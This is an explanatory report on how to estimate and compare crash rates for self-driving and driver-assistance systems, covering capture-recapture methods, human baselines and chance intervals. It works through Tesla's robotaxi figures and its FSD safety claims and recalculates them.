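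The reporting order creates another link between the lists. Companies must report crashes they learn about from the news, so a list drawn from news stories will overlap heavily with the list of a company that obeys the rule. An analyst who ignores this will overrate the company's own monitoring. The reports include the source of the company's information, which companies may not redact, so an analyst could remove much of the problem by using only the crashes that a company learned about from its cars. Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. This will happen if owners complain mainly when the company hasn't already contacted them.

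A third list can show whether the first two are linked. In the earlier example, the developer's list of 80 events and the outside list of 50 had 40 in common, which gave an estimate of 100. Suppose insurers supply a third list of 40 events, of which 16 are on the developer's list, 10 are on the first outside list and 8 are on both. Comparing the developer's list with the insurers' gives 80 × 40 / 16 = 200, and comparing the first outside list with the insurers' gives 50 × 40 / 10 = 200. Both estimates are twice the original 100, which suggests that the first two lists favour the same events.

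The three lists can also produce a single estimate that allows for such links. Write $n_{110}$ for the number of events on the first and second lists but not the third, and so on for the other combinations. The number on no list is then

$$n_{000} = \frac{n_{111}\, n_{100}\, n_{010}\, n_{001}}{n_{110}\, n_{101}\, n_{011}} = \frac{8 \times 32 \times 8 \times 22}{32 \times 8 \times 2} = 88$$

The lists contain 112 different events, so the total is again 200. This formula allows for a link between any two lists, but assumes that the link is equally strong among events that are on the third list and events that aren't. We can't test that assumption with three lists. Adding more lists also can't reveal a kind of crash that could not appear on any of them, such as one where a car hits a post in a place with no signal and its owner tells nobody.

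NHTSA is in the best position to try this on Level 2 crashes. It has the unredacted company reports, complaints from vehicle owners and access to police records, although a police report may not show whether driver assistance was on. The unreported claims in Tesla's complaint and warranty systems would have added crashes that no other list contains, but NHTSA stopped asking for them in October 2025.

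## Choosing denominators and baselines

An analyst with a complete list of crashes still has to choose what to divide the total by and which human baseline to compare the rate with. These choices can change the result more than missing reports do. Based on their first 14 crashes, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin look either nearly nine times as crash-prone as human drivers or slightly less crash-prone than them, depending on the baseline.

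### What to divide by

| Divide crashes by | Question it answers | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | How often does the car crash over a given distance? | Highway miles are easier than city miles |
| Trips | How likely is a crash on the way from A to B? | Trips differ in length and route |
| Vehicles | How many crashes will a fleet of this size have in a year? | A taxi drives much further than a private car |
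| Hours | How often does the car crash in a given time on the road? | A fast car covers more ground in an hour |
| Encounters with a hazard | How well does the car handle this hazard? | Someone has to count the encounters, including any the car missed |

Crash rates are usually given per mile, but a passenger cares about the risk per trip. Suppose people and a robotaxi both crash once per five million highway miles and once per million city miles. A person drives to the airport on 8 miles of highway and 2 miles of city street, for a rate of 3.6 crashes per million trips. The robotaxi avoids highways and takes 12 miles of city streets, for a rate of 12 crashes per million trips. The robotaxi trip is more than three times as risky, even though the two crash equally often per mile on each type of road. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano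 and colleagues, 2023) reports that driverless services open to the public kept to surface streets in 2023. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver.

Crashes per vehicle matter to whoever insures or repairs the fleet. At the same crash rate per mile, a robotaxi that covers 60,000 miles a year will have five times as many crashes as a private car that covers 12,000. Crashes per hour are useful in slow traffic. If two cars crash equally often per hour, the one averaging 10 mph will have three times as many crashes per mile as the one averaging 30 mph.

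The best denominator for a specific fault is the number of times the system encountered a situation where that fault could occur. Grzelewski reports that federal regulators are investigating Waymo cars that illegally passed stopped school buses. Suppose a fleet does this 20 times in 100 million miles. That is once per five million miles, but once per hundred encounters if the fleet met only 2,000 stopped school buses. Outsiders can't work this out without the fleet's logs, and even the logs can undercount encounters, because a car won't log a school bus it fails to recognise. The count has to come from another source, such as people reviewing a sample of the video.

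### Weighting by road type

In this example, the system and human drivers each cover 100 million miles, with the same crash rates of one per five million highway miles and one per million city miles.

| | Highway miles | City miles | Highway crashes | City crashes | All crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 90 million | 10 million | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| People | 30 million | 70 million | 6 | 70 | 76 |

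The system drives no better than people on either type of road, but it has 63% fewer crashes per mile overall because it drives a larger share of its miles on the safer type.

To remove the error, calculate how many crashes people would have had on the roads the system actually used:

$$\text{expected crashes} = \frac{90\text{ million}}{5\text{ million}} + \frac{10\text{ million}}{1\text{ million}} = 18 + 10 = 28$$

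The system had 28 crashes, so the ratio of actual to expected crashes is 1 and the advantage disappears. Weighting in the other direction, by applying the system's rates to the roads people use, gives 6 + 70 = 76 crashes, the same number people had.

The two methods can give different results. Suppose the system crashes half as often as people on highways, once per 10 million miles, and twice as often in cities, once per 500,000 miles. Over 90 million highway miles and 10 million city miles, the mix it drives now, it has 9 + 20 = 29 crashes, and people would have 28. Over 30 million highway miles and 70 million city miles, the mix people drive, it would have 3 + 140 = 143 crashes, and people have 76. A developer could truthfully say that the system does about as well as people where it operates, and a critic would also be right that it would nearly double crashes if it replaced people everywhere.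 Publishing a separate rate for each type of road would show why both are right.

The mix of roads can also change over time. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, reports that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of the miles in Tesla's driver-assistance figures within a year. At the invented rates above, that shift alone would raise the overall crash rate by 10%.

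Weighting can correct only for conditions recorded for both the crashes and the miles. Scanlon and colleagues could adjust for place, road type and vehicle type, but not for weather, time of day or traffic density, because public mileage data don't include them.

### Building a human baseline

Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, built their baselines from public police and mileage records for 2021. The baselines varied most by location. After a correction for unreported crashes, people driving passenger vehicles on surface streets had 5.55 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, 1.88 in the Phoenix area and 1.78 nationally. A robotaxi with three injury crashes per million miles would look dangerous compared with the national baseline but safe compared with San Francisco's. Leaving out highways raised the national rate of police-reported crashes by 18%, and leaving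 out heavy vehicles and motorcycles raised it by 5%.

All of these adjustments raise the human rate and so help Waymo. They are reasonable, since a robotaxi on San Francisco streets should be compared with a San Francisco baseline, and anyone can repeat the calculation from public records. But Scanlon and colleagues did not adjust for vehicle age. That adjustment would probably work against Waymo because, as Koopman observes in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, its cars are newer, and so safer, than average.

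A baseline must also count the same thing as the system's own rate. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash involving two vehicles. A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the matching human figure is the number of crashed vehicles. In 2021 US police recorded 6.1 million crashes involving 10.8 million vehicles over 3.13 trillion miles of driving, or one crash per 513,000 miles and one crashed vehicle per 289,000 miles. Scanlon and colleagues found that six earlier publications had compared a system's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate, which made people look safer than they are.

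People also leave many crashes out of police records. NHTSA estimates that they don't report 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure someone without killing anyone. To correct for this, an analyst divides the reported crashes by the share that people do report. On surface streets nationally, police records contain about 3.09 property-damage crashes and 1.22 injury crashes per million miles, counted by vehicle:

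$$\frac{3.09}{1-0.60} + \frac{1.22}{1-0.32} \approx 7.7 + 1.8 = 9.5$$

Scanlon and colleagues get 9.44 crashes per million miles from the unrounded figures, more than double the 4.31 in police records. An older study that recorded people's driving with instruments put the unreported share of property-damage crashes at 84%, which would raise the total to 21.0. In San Francisco, another instrumented study, mostly of ride-hailing drivers, found 64.9, compared with 10.5 to 17.9 in the corrected police figures. Some of those drivers may have worked in busier areas, and some of their crashes may have been too minor for a federal report.

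With estimates this far apart, a comparison that includes every scrape is largely inconclusive. Comparing only crashes serious enough that people usually report them is safer, though the reporting threshold varies by state. A crash is reportable in Arizona at $300 of damage, in California at $1,000, and in Pennsylvania when a vehicle needs a tow.

The choice of comparison drivers also matters. The average driver is the right baseline for estimating how crash totals would change if a robotaxi fleet replaced a cross-section of today's driving. But robotaxis may mostly replace professional drivers. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports a Hunter College analysis that used New York City's for-hire drivers as the baseline. It found that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times theirs, and that Waymo's rate in the San Francisco Bay Area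 was more than three times theirs. IIHS found a 68% advantage for Waymo, but for a different class of crash and against a different baseline. The Hunter College comparison changes the city as well as the type of driver, so it can't show that a Bay Area taxi driver would do better than a Waymo car.

### How much could be chance?

A fleet with a steady crash rate still has more crashes in some months than in others. If crashes happen independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when the average is known. An analyst can also work backward from the observed count to find which averages fit it.

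For 14 crashes, the 95% interval runs from 7.7 to 23.5. If the true average were 7.7, a fleet would have 14 or more crashes only 2.5% of the time. If it were 23.5, the fleet would have 14 or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

$$P(X \ge 14 \mid \mu = 7.7) \approx 0.025 \qquad P(X \le 14 \mid \mu = 23.5) \approx 0.025$$

The count plus or minus twice its square root gives a quick approximation of 6.5 to 21.5. Neither version accounts for errors in the mileage or missing crashes.

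A fleet with no crashes at all still has an upper limit on its rate. If the true rate is $r$ per mile, the chance of no events in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. Setting that chance at 5% gives the rule of three:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a fleet drives a million miles without an injury crash, its operator can claim with 95% confidence that the injury crash rate is below three per million miles, but not that it is zero.

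Claims about deaths need far more driving. Koopman takes one fatal crash per 100 million miles as a rough human rate. Showing that a system is no worse requires 3/n to be at most that rate, so the fleet must drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A system twice as safe as people would have only a 22% chance of doing so. After one fatal crash, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles. Scanlon and colleagues count 1.96 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Using that baseline would cut Koopman's 300 million miles to 153 million, while a baseline of newer cars would raise the requirement again.

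Scanlon and colleagues also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference from people:

| True crash rate compared with people | Police-reported crashes | Injury crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% lower | 2.3 million miles | 4.4 million | 349 million |
| 50% lower | 5.3 million | 12.9 million | 1.0 billion |
| 25% lower | 25.4 million | 61.4 million | 4.9 billion |

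A company can't fairly base a claim about lives saved on a low rate of minor crashes without evidence that its serious crashes fall in the same proportion.

### What pooling software versions hides

Developers usually reach these distances by adding up miles from many versions of their software. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles without an injury crash, installs an update, and drives another 50,000 without one. The pooled record gives an upper limit of 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, while the miles driven since the update give a limit of 60 per million. The lower figure applies to the new version only if the update didn't make the car less safe. Koopman's own arithmetic assumes that updates never create a new defect, which he counts among its "wildly favorable assumptions."

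Pooling can also be unfair to a developer, because the average still includes crashes caused by faults it has fixed. But a developer that updates its software every month may never drive far enough on one version to measure that version's injury rate. The best compromise is to publish the pooled rate along with the crashes and miles for each version.

### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with safety monitors in the cars. After about eight months, it had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Gioino's *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 to get one crash per 57,000 miles. Tesla gives one minor collision per 229,000 miles for people driving its cars, and an estimate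 attributed to NHTSA gives one crash per 500,000 miles for American drivers. Gioino concluded that the robotaxis crashed about four times as often as people by Tesla's figure and eight times as often by the NHTSA estimate.

The 95% interval for the robotaxis' crash rate runs from one per 104,000 miles to one per 34,000. Both human figures lie well outside it, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The mileage and the baselines are open to more serious objections.

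Tesla never confirmed the 800,000-mile figure. Electrek extrapolated it from Tesla's earnings data, as EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) notes. Such estimates can be far off. Electrek's earlier *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* took about 500,000 miles through November from a Tesla chart and calculated one crash per 55,000 miles. Later coverage put the same total at 700,000 miles, which would make the rate one crash per 78,000.

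Gioino also describes the 700,000 as paid miles. If that is right, the total leaves out driving without passengers, while the crash count includes crashes that happened during it. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes with no passengers aboard. If a quarter of all driving was unpaid, the cars covered about 1.07 million miles and crashed once every 76,000 miles. But the missing miles alone can't explain the difference from Tesla's figure of 229,000 miles per collision, because matching it would take 3.2 million miles, four times the estimate.

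The baselines matter more. The 500,000-mile figure is close to what you get by counting each police-recorded crash once, however many cars were in it. It also leaves out crashes that people don't report, while Tesla's 14 include one in which a car backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph. Tesla's 229,000-mile figure probably leaves out contacts that slight as well. The surface-street baselines from Scanlon and colleagues give very different results:

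| Human baseline | Miles per crash | Crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-recorded crashes, each counted once | 500,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Tesla's figure for minor collisions | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Vehicles in police-recorded crashes, surface streets | 232,000 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| The same, if people don't report 60% of property-damage crashes | 106,000 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
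| The same, if they don't report 84% | 47,600 | 16.8 | 0.8 |

The last two rows come closest to the events Tesla has to report. They slightly favor Tesla, because the 2025 reporting rules leave out low-damage crashes in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi. They are also national figures, and Austin's rate could be higher or lower. Allowing for chance as well, Tesla's cars crashed between half and three times as often as human drivers. That is much less damning than "eight times", but it is a poor result for cars with a monitor aboard to prevent crashes. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors prevented.

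Another robotaxi fleet provides a baseline that doesn't depend on what people tell the police. In autumn 2025, Electrek counted 1,267 Waymo crashes in federal reports and over 125 million driverless miles, or one crash per 98,600 miles. Tesla's crash rate was about 1.7 times Waymo's. The real gap may be wider, because many of Waymo's reports date from when the rules covered more minor crashes, and some may involve cars driven by a person, whose miles aren't in the total.

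Tesla's defenders argue that other drivers caused many of these crashes. The company published all 17 of its crash narratives in the spring of 2026, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, described two crashes reported between mid-June and mid-July in which human drivers hit stationary Teslas. It is legitimate to count only crashes that the car caused, but the human baseline must then exclude crashes in which the driver was blameless. None of the baselines in the table does so. Insurance claims for damage to other people come closer, because they depend on who was liable.

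### The figures by November 2026

Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. In July its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the driverless cars had "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles, and that any reports involved others hitting stationary Teslas (Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026)). Two of the four reports Walford describes from mid-May to mid-June don't fit that account, unless those cars still had monitors. In one, a remote operator drove a car into a tree stump in Houston at 2 mph. In the other, a car in Dallas hit a chain across a parking entrance.

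Tesla has not defined "notable". If it means an injury crash, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, over four times the corrected national rate for human drivers. Live in the Future's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents* used a human rate of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles from a Waymo study. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.06 injury crashes in 380,000 miles and have a 35% chance of none. To show it was better, Tesla would have needed about 1.08 million miles without an injury crash, or 1.7 million with one.

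Tesla has since driven that far. Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with monitors and 24 without, and puts the driverless mileage at nearly two million. A crash rate based on that mileage should count only the 24 crashes without monitors, because the cars with monitors drove other miles. The same problem arises with the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, because humans were supervising in four of its eight reported crashes (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*).

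The 24 driverless crashes amount to about 12 per million miles, with a 95% interval of 7.7 to 17.9. Human drivers have an estimated 9.4 crashes per million miles under the lower correction for unreported crashes and 21.0 under the higher one, so the driverless cars could be crashing about as often as people or clearly less often.

Remote operators complicate crash counts. Motorhead found three crashes since January in which a person was steering the car remotely, and Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all of them. A passenger would want to include those crashes, since remote driving is part of the service. Someone judging the software should list them separately. They still matter for that purpose, because in most cases the operator took over after the car had stopped or couldn't continue.

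Motorhead also describes a surge in driverless crashes, which rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But the cars were driving much further, and their crash rate fell. Up to Elluswamy's announcement on 22 July, they had between 16 and 24 crashes per million miles, depending on how many of July's three crashes came before that date. From then until the end of September, they had between 9 and 11. With so few early crashes, chance could explain part of the improvement.

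Motorhead mentions one injury crash among the driverless cars. At Live in the Future's rate of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average 5.6 in two million miles and have one or none only 2.5% of the time. That would be good evidence that Tesla's cars injure people less often. At the corrected national rate of 1.78, human drivers would average 3.6 and have one or none 13% of the time, which is much weaker evidence. Live in the Future concedes that Tesla's cars probably drive in areas with fewer crashes than its baseline assumes. To settle the question, Tesla would need to publish its driverless miles by city and road type, and someone would need to calculate how often human drivers crash on the same streets.

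## Tesla's safety claim recalculated by outsiders

Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the Level 2 system in their own cars. Chance therefore affects the results much less than it does for Tesla's robotaxis. Most of the dispute is about what Tesla compares those miles with.

In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that "a car on FSD being 10x safer" would drive sales. Robyn Denholm, who chairs the board, repeated the figure at the November shareholder meeting, where Elon Musk showed a chart claiming "85% less crashes". Reuters examined these claims in May 2026 and found two methods behind them. The ten-times figure pooled FSD with Autopilot. Tesla intended Autopilot for highways, where crashes are rarer, so including it lengthened the average distance between crashes. The multiple later fell to nine, according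 to InsideEVs' *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More*, and it never described FSD alone. In November 2025 Tesla left Autopilot out and calculated a multiple of about seven, equivalent to 85% fewer crashes.

*A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes an earlier change to Tesla's statistics. In January 2022, the company revised its past reports to fit new categories and made other small adjustments.

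### How Tesla arrives at seven

The first results under the November method, listed in Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025), were 715 major collisions in just over 3.6 billion North American miles. Tesla put the US average at one per 698,781 miles:

$$\frac{5{,}109{,}476 \text{ miles per major collision with FSD}}{698{,}781 \text{ miles per major collision, US average}} \approx 7.3$$

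Tesla calls a collision major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. It attributes the collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact.

To calculate the US average, Tesla takes the Federal Highway Administration's estimate of the total miles vehicles travel in a year and divides it by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes covered by the Crash Investigation Sampling System. This system is a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow.

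Neither source separates highways from other roads in a way that matches Tesla's data, so Tesla estimated the split from its own manually driven cars. It measured how their crash rates on and off highways differed from their overall rate, then applied the same proportions to the national rate. Tesla estimated the national rate of minor collisions similarly, from the ratio of minor to major collisions among its manually driven cars. Its claim of seven times fewer minor collisions therefore uses no federal data on minor collisions, and any error in the baseline for major collisions causes the same percentage error in the baseline for minor ones.

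### Airbags on one side, tow trucks on the other

The largest error is that the comparison counts airbag deployments for Teslas but tow-away crashes for the federal total. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. The federal total also includes every vehicle in a tow-away crash, so a car that drives off with a scraped bumper counts if the car it hit needed a tow. A Tesla in the same position would not count in Tesla's figure. Tesla says it chose the tow-away sample because those crashes were closest in severity to its own major collisions, but the same federal data also records airbag deployments.

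Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, recalculated Tesla's claim of being ten times safer for Reuters, using airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison. The ratio fell to about three, and two other researchers vetted the result. Benedetti doesn't conclude that FSD is three times safer, because Tesla's other errors still affect that figure. Tesla changed its method in November but kept tow-away crashes as its baseline. If the same correction applies to the newer figure, it falls from 7.3 to roughly 2.4.

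Tesla's own numbers point the same way. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the February 2026 figures: one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, one per 2.2 million in Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and one per 660,000 for the US average. FSD's multiple had risen to eight, which splits into two parts:

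$$\frac{5.3}{0.66} = \frac{5.3}{2.2} \times \frac{2.2}{0.66} \approx 2.4 \times 3.3$$

The 3.3 figure is the apparent advantage of manually driven Teslas, so FSD can't be the cause of it. Benedetti's correction would remove nearly all of that advantage, and airbags in manually driven Teslas would then deploy about as often as those in the average American car.

The rise from 7.3 to eight came only partly from FSD, whose distance between major collisions grew by 4%. Tesla's estimate of that distance for the average American vehicle fell by 6%. By November 2026 Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions, according to Motorhead.

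### Roads, cars and lost data

Tesla's November figures also contain a road-mix error, which shows up as soon as you look at the two road types separately. FSD's advantage over the US average was 5.9 times on highways and about five times elsewhere, yet the combined figure was seven. The combined figure is higher than both because FSD drove 64% of its miles on highways, more than Americans in general do. At Tesla's own baselines of one crash per 1.5 million highway miles and one per 505,000 other miles, average vehicles on FSD's mix of roads would have crashed at this rate:

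$$\frac{0.64}{1{,}500{,}000} + \frac{0.36}{505{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{880{,}000}$$

That lowers the multiple from 7.3 to 5.8, even before correcting for airbags. With both corrections it is about two.

Koopman suspects that the borrowed highway split is badly wrong. In Tesla's baseline, crashes are 2.97 times as frequent per mile off highways as on them, whereas NHTSA's fatality rate is 1.92 times higher for *rural* driving. Koopman multiplies the two and gets a discrepancy of 5.7, large enough to outweigh any benefit from FSD. This check doesn't work as it stands, because rural roads include many that aren't highways in Tesla's sense, and a high rate of deaths per mile can come from deadlier crashes rather than more frequent ones. A wrong split also wouldn't change the overall result much. If the true ratio were two instead of three, and Tesla's overall baseline stayed the same, the road-matched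 multiple would be 6.3 instead of 5.8. But Koopman is right that Tesla's rule for classifying a road as a highway is unclear, and the separate highway and city multiples depend heavily on it.

The difference in age also inflates Tesla's claim, by an uncertain amount, since Teslas are 4.1 years old on average and American vehicles overall are 12.8. Tesla's oldest cars, which lack active safety features, have a major collision every 855,000 miles, about 2.6 times as often as its newer ones. The missing features must explain some of that difference, but the owners and the cars differ in other ways too. Tesla presents these old cars as a reasonable stand-in for the average American vehicle because they are about as old and typically lack driver-assistance features. The two crash rates look similar only because of the tow-away error. With Benedetti's correction, the average vehicle would go about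 two million miles between airbag crashes, more than twice as far as an old Tesla.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) observes that the national average also includes drunk drivers and other people no careful owner would compare themselves with. Nobody has calculated how much this affects Tesla's claim.

Tesla's data links miss some crashes, which also makes its cars look safer. If the links missed a tenth of major collisions, counting those would lower the February multiple only modestly, from 8.0 to 7.2, but Koopman knows of several fatal crashes among those missed.

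Two errors make human drivers look safer than they are, which puts Tesla at a disadvantage in the comparison. The federal sample contains only crashes that police recorded. The federal mileage also includes trucks and motorcycles, while the crash sample leaves out crashes in which no passenger vehicle needed a tow. Neither error is likely to change the result by anything close to a factor of three.

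### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Tesla replies that the national average only reinforces its main evidence, the comparison with its own manually driven cars. It calls this comparison "the most direct and statistically valid" because both groups belong to one fleet and report over the same data links. The comparison is much better because it counts airbag crashes on both sides, narrows the gap in vehicle age, and largely cancels out the effect of lost data, provided the links fail equally often with FSD on and off.

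Koopman calculated a much smaller advantage from the November figures, a multiple of 1.8 for highways. In July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, claimed that FSD goes twice as many miles between collisions as manual driving, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles* (2026). Tesla has meanwhile been advertising a multiple of nine.

The most detailed figures are in Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard the company compiled for European regulators. It covers January to October 2025 in North America and sorts roads into four classes. Overall, cars using FSD went 2.5 times as far between major collisions as manually driven Teslas with active safety features. But 63% of the FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of the manual ones. Applying the manual crash rates to the roads on which people used FSD gives:

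| Road class | FSD miles (millions) | FSD major collisions | Expected at manual rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 142 | 257 |
| Arterial | 201 | 29 | 92 |
| Urban collector | 423 | 162 | 321 |
| Local street | 82 | 49 | 82 |
| All | 1,912 | 382 | 752 |

The advantage falls from 2.5 to 2.0, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 2.2 after allowing for chance. FSD had fewer collisions than expected on every class of road. If the system provides no benefit, something else must explain a twofold difference between cars from the same maker on the same kinds of road.

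Driver choice is the leading possible explanation. Drivers can turn FSD off whenever they like, and Reuters cites research showing that people often avoid using driver assistance in complicated traffic. Tesla concedes that its fleet data do not control for congestion, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. It tells regulators to read the results as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment", but calls the benefit "clear and undeniable" on its public methodology page.

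Driver choice alone could account for a factor of two. Suppose FSD has no effect on crashes, and people crash once per ten million easy miles and once per million hard ones, such as those on a dark road in heavy rain. If 2% of FSD miles and 15% of manual miles are hard, the manual crash rate will be about twice the FSD rate. Drivers would have to be very selective about when they used FSD, but they had plenty of room to be, since FSD accounted for only about 7% of the miles in this comparison.

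The year-on-year figures are the best evidence in Tesla's favour, but they don't settle whether FSD is safer than manual driving. Off highways, cars using FSD had 77 major collisions in the first ten months of 2024, when manual rates predicted 96. In the same months of 2025 they had 240, when manual rates predicted 496. The predicted number rose from 1.2 times the actual number to 2.1 times, while FSD mileage off highways grew more than fivefold. If drivers' choices about using FSD hadn't changed, the software must have improved, most likely with version 13 at the end of 2024. But that improvement doesn't show how safe FSD was to begin with. If drivers' choices alone halved FSD's collision rate in both years, the software made city driving considerably more dangerous in 2024 and was only about as safe as manual driving by 2025.

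The cars and drivers also differ between the two groups. Tesla limited the FSD group to cars with its newer Hardware 4 computer but doesn't appear to have limited the manual group the same way, so the FSD cars are probably newer on average. Koopman adds that people who pay for FSD may be older, more careful drivers, or live in places with better roads. Tesla could remove much of this uncertainty by comparing the same owners in the same cars with FSD on and off.

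### The five-second window

When a driver takes over from FSD and crashes six seconds later, Tesla counts it as a manual crash. NHTSA's reporting order uses a 30-second window. In the comparison between Teslas, Tesla's shorter window both removes the crash from FSD's record and adds it to the manual one.

The size of the effect is unknown. To cancel the twofold advantage, a longer window would have to move about 350 of the 12,668 major collisions in the manual group to FSD. That is under 3% of the manual total, but nearly as many as the 382 that Tesla attributed to FSD.

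Federal crash reports offer a rough check, because Tesla has to file them under the 30-second rule. Motorhead counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments in Tesla's driver-assistance reports for January to September 2026. Early that year, Tesla owners were driving about 20 million miles a day with FSD. At that pace and Tesla's published crash rate, there would be around 1,000 major collisions in nine months under the five-second rule. If the longer window nearly doubled the count, the federal reports should show close to 2,000. This is weak evidence, because the reports cover only the United States and NHTSA is auditing Tesla over late filings. Still, it suggests that the five-second window exaggerates FSD's advantage but isn't the main source of it.

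Motorhead reads the federal reports as a sign of declining safety, because airbag crashes rose by 160% on highways and 186% elsewhere in a year. But FSD mileage also grew substantially, a larger share of it was in cities, and Tesla has been repairing the systems that detect crashes. These changes could explain some or all of the increase.

### Newer figures from Europe

Tesla's European results look better than its American ones but rest on very few crashes. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres with FSD, against 627 in 1,296 million kilometres of manual driving with active safety features on. From these figures, Tesla calculates that FSD has 4.1 times fewer crashes per kilometre, down from 5.2 times fewer in July.

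Comparing highways with highways and other roads with other roads lowers the figure from 4.1 to 3.4. With only 12 collisions, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about two to over six. The data come from the first few months after Dutch regulators approved the system. The same questions about who used it, and when, apply to these data.

### What Tesla's former employees saw

Reuters also interviewed nine former data labelers, who annotate video from customers' cars to train FSD, and a former self-driving engineer. The labelers described cars that failed to pull over for emergency vehicles and one that hit a concrete wall after failing to brake on a freeway off-ramp. Another drove into a construction zone and nearly struck workers. Two people recalled near misses with children. Seven of the nine labelers said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them.

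Reuters did not see the videos. The labelers saw only clips Tesla assigned to them, and part of their job was to pick out bad driving, so their accounts can't show how often FSD fails. But the accounts are good evidence that particular failures happened and that people at Tesla knew about them. Five former employees said that whole teams worked on FSD's trouble with school buses.

All of this is consistent with the twofold advantage. If FSD drives 20 million miles a day and has one major collision per 5.3 million miles, it would be involved in nearly four airbag crashes a day, plus milder crashes and near misses. Staff who review the worst footage would regularly see alarming clips even if the system crashed half as often as people.

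One former employee said that screens in Tesla's Utah office displayed the miles between driver interventions, which "would go up and down like the stock market" without consistent improvement. Publishing those figures would help outsiders a great deal, because crash counts leave out the failures that drivers catch in time.

### What remains of the claim

The multiples of seven to ten compare different kinds of crash on different mixes of road, so they do not measure the effect of FSD. Much of the apparent advantage also appears when people drive Teslas themselves. Tesla's estimate that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year relies on these multiples, so it is unsupported too. It also assumes that every American vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles, would become a Tesla using FSD, and Tesla's report contains no separate figures for deaths.

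Whether FSD makes driving safer is still unclear. Koopman wrote in November 2025 that a fair test might or might not find it more dangerous switched on than off, and that Tesla's report supported no useful conclusion either way. The later breakdown by road class makes some benefit more plausible, but it can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of drivers choosing when to use it.

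Nobody in government has publicly tested the claim. NHTSA referred Reuters' questions about it to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment. In a letter of 16 June, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's statistics or requested the data behind them (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They also asked about the five-second window and lost telemetry, and urged the agency to require companies to disclose the data and methods behind any public safety claim.

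Disclosure would settle the arithmetic, but a randomized trial would be the cleanest way to settle whether FSD helps. Tesla could give a year of FSD to a random half of a group of owners who don't have it, then count every airbag crash in both halves, whether or not the system was on. The comparison would then not depend on when drivers choose to use FSD or on the five-second window. If the owners who received FSD used it for 40% of their miles and it halved their crash rate on those miles, their total crashes would fall by a fifth. At 10,000 miles a year per car, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with about 80,000 cars in each half, out of the more than three million Teslas on American roads.

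## Waymo's crash rate and the failures it does not show

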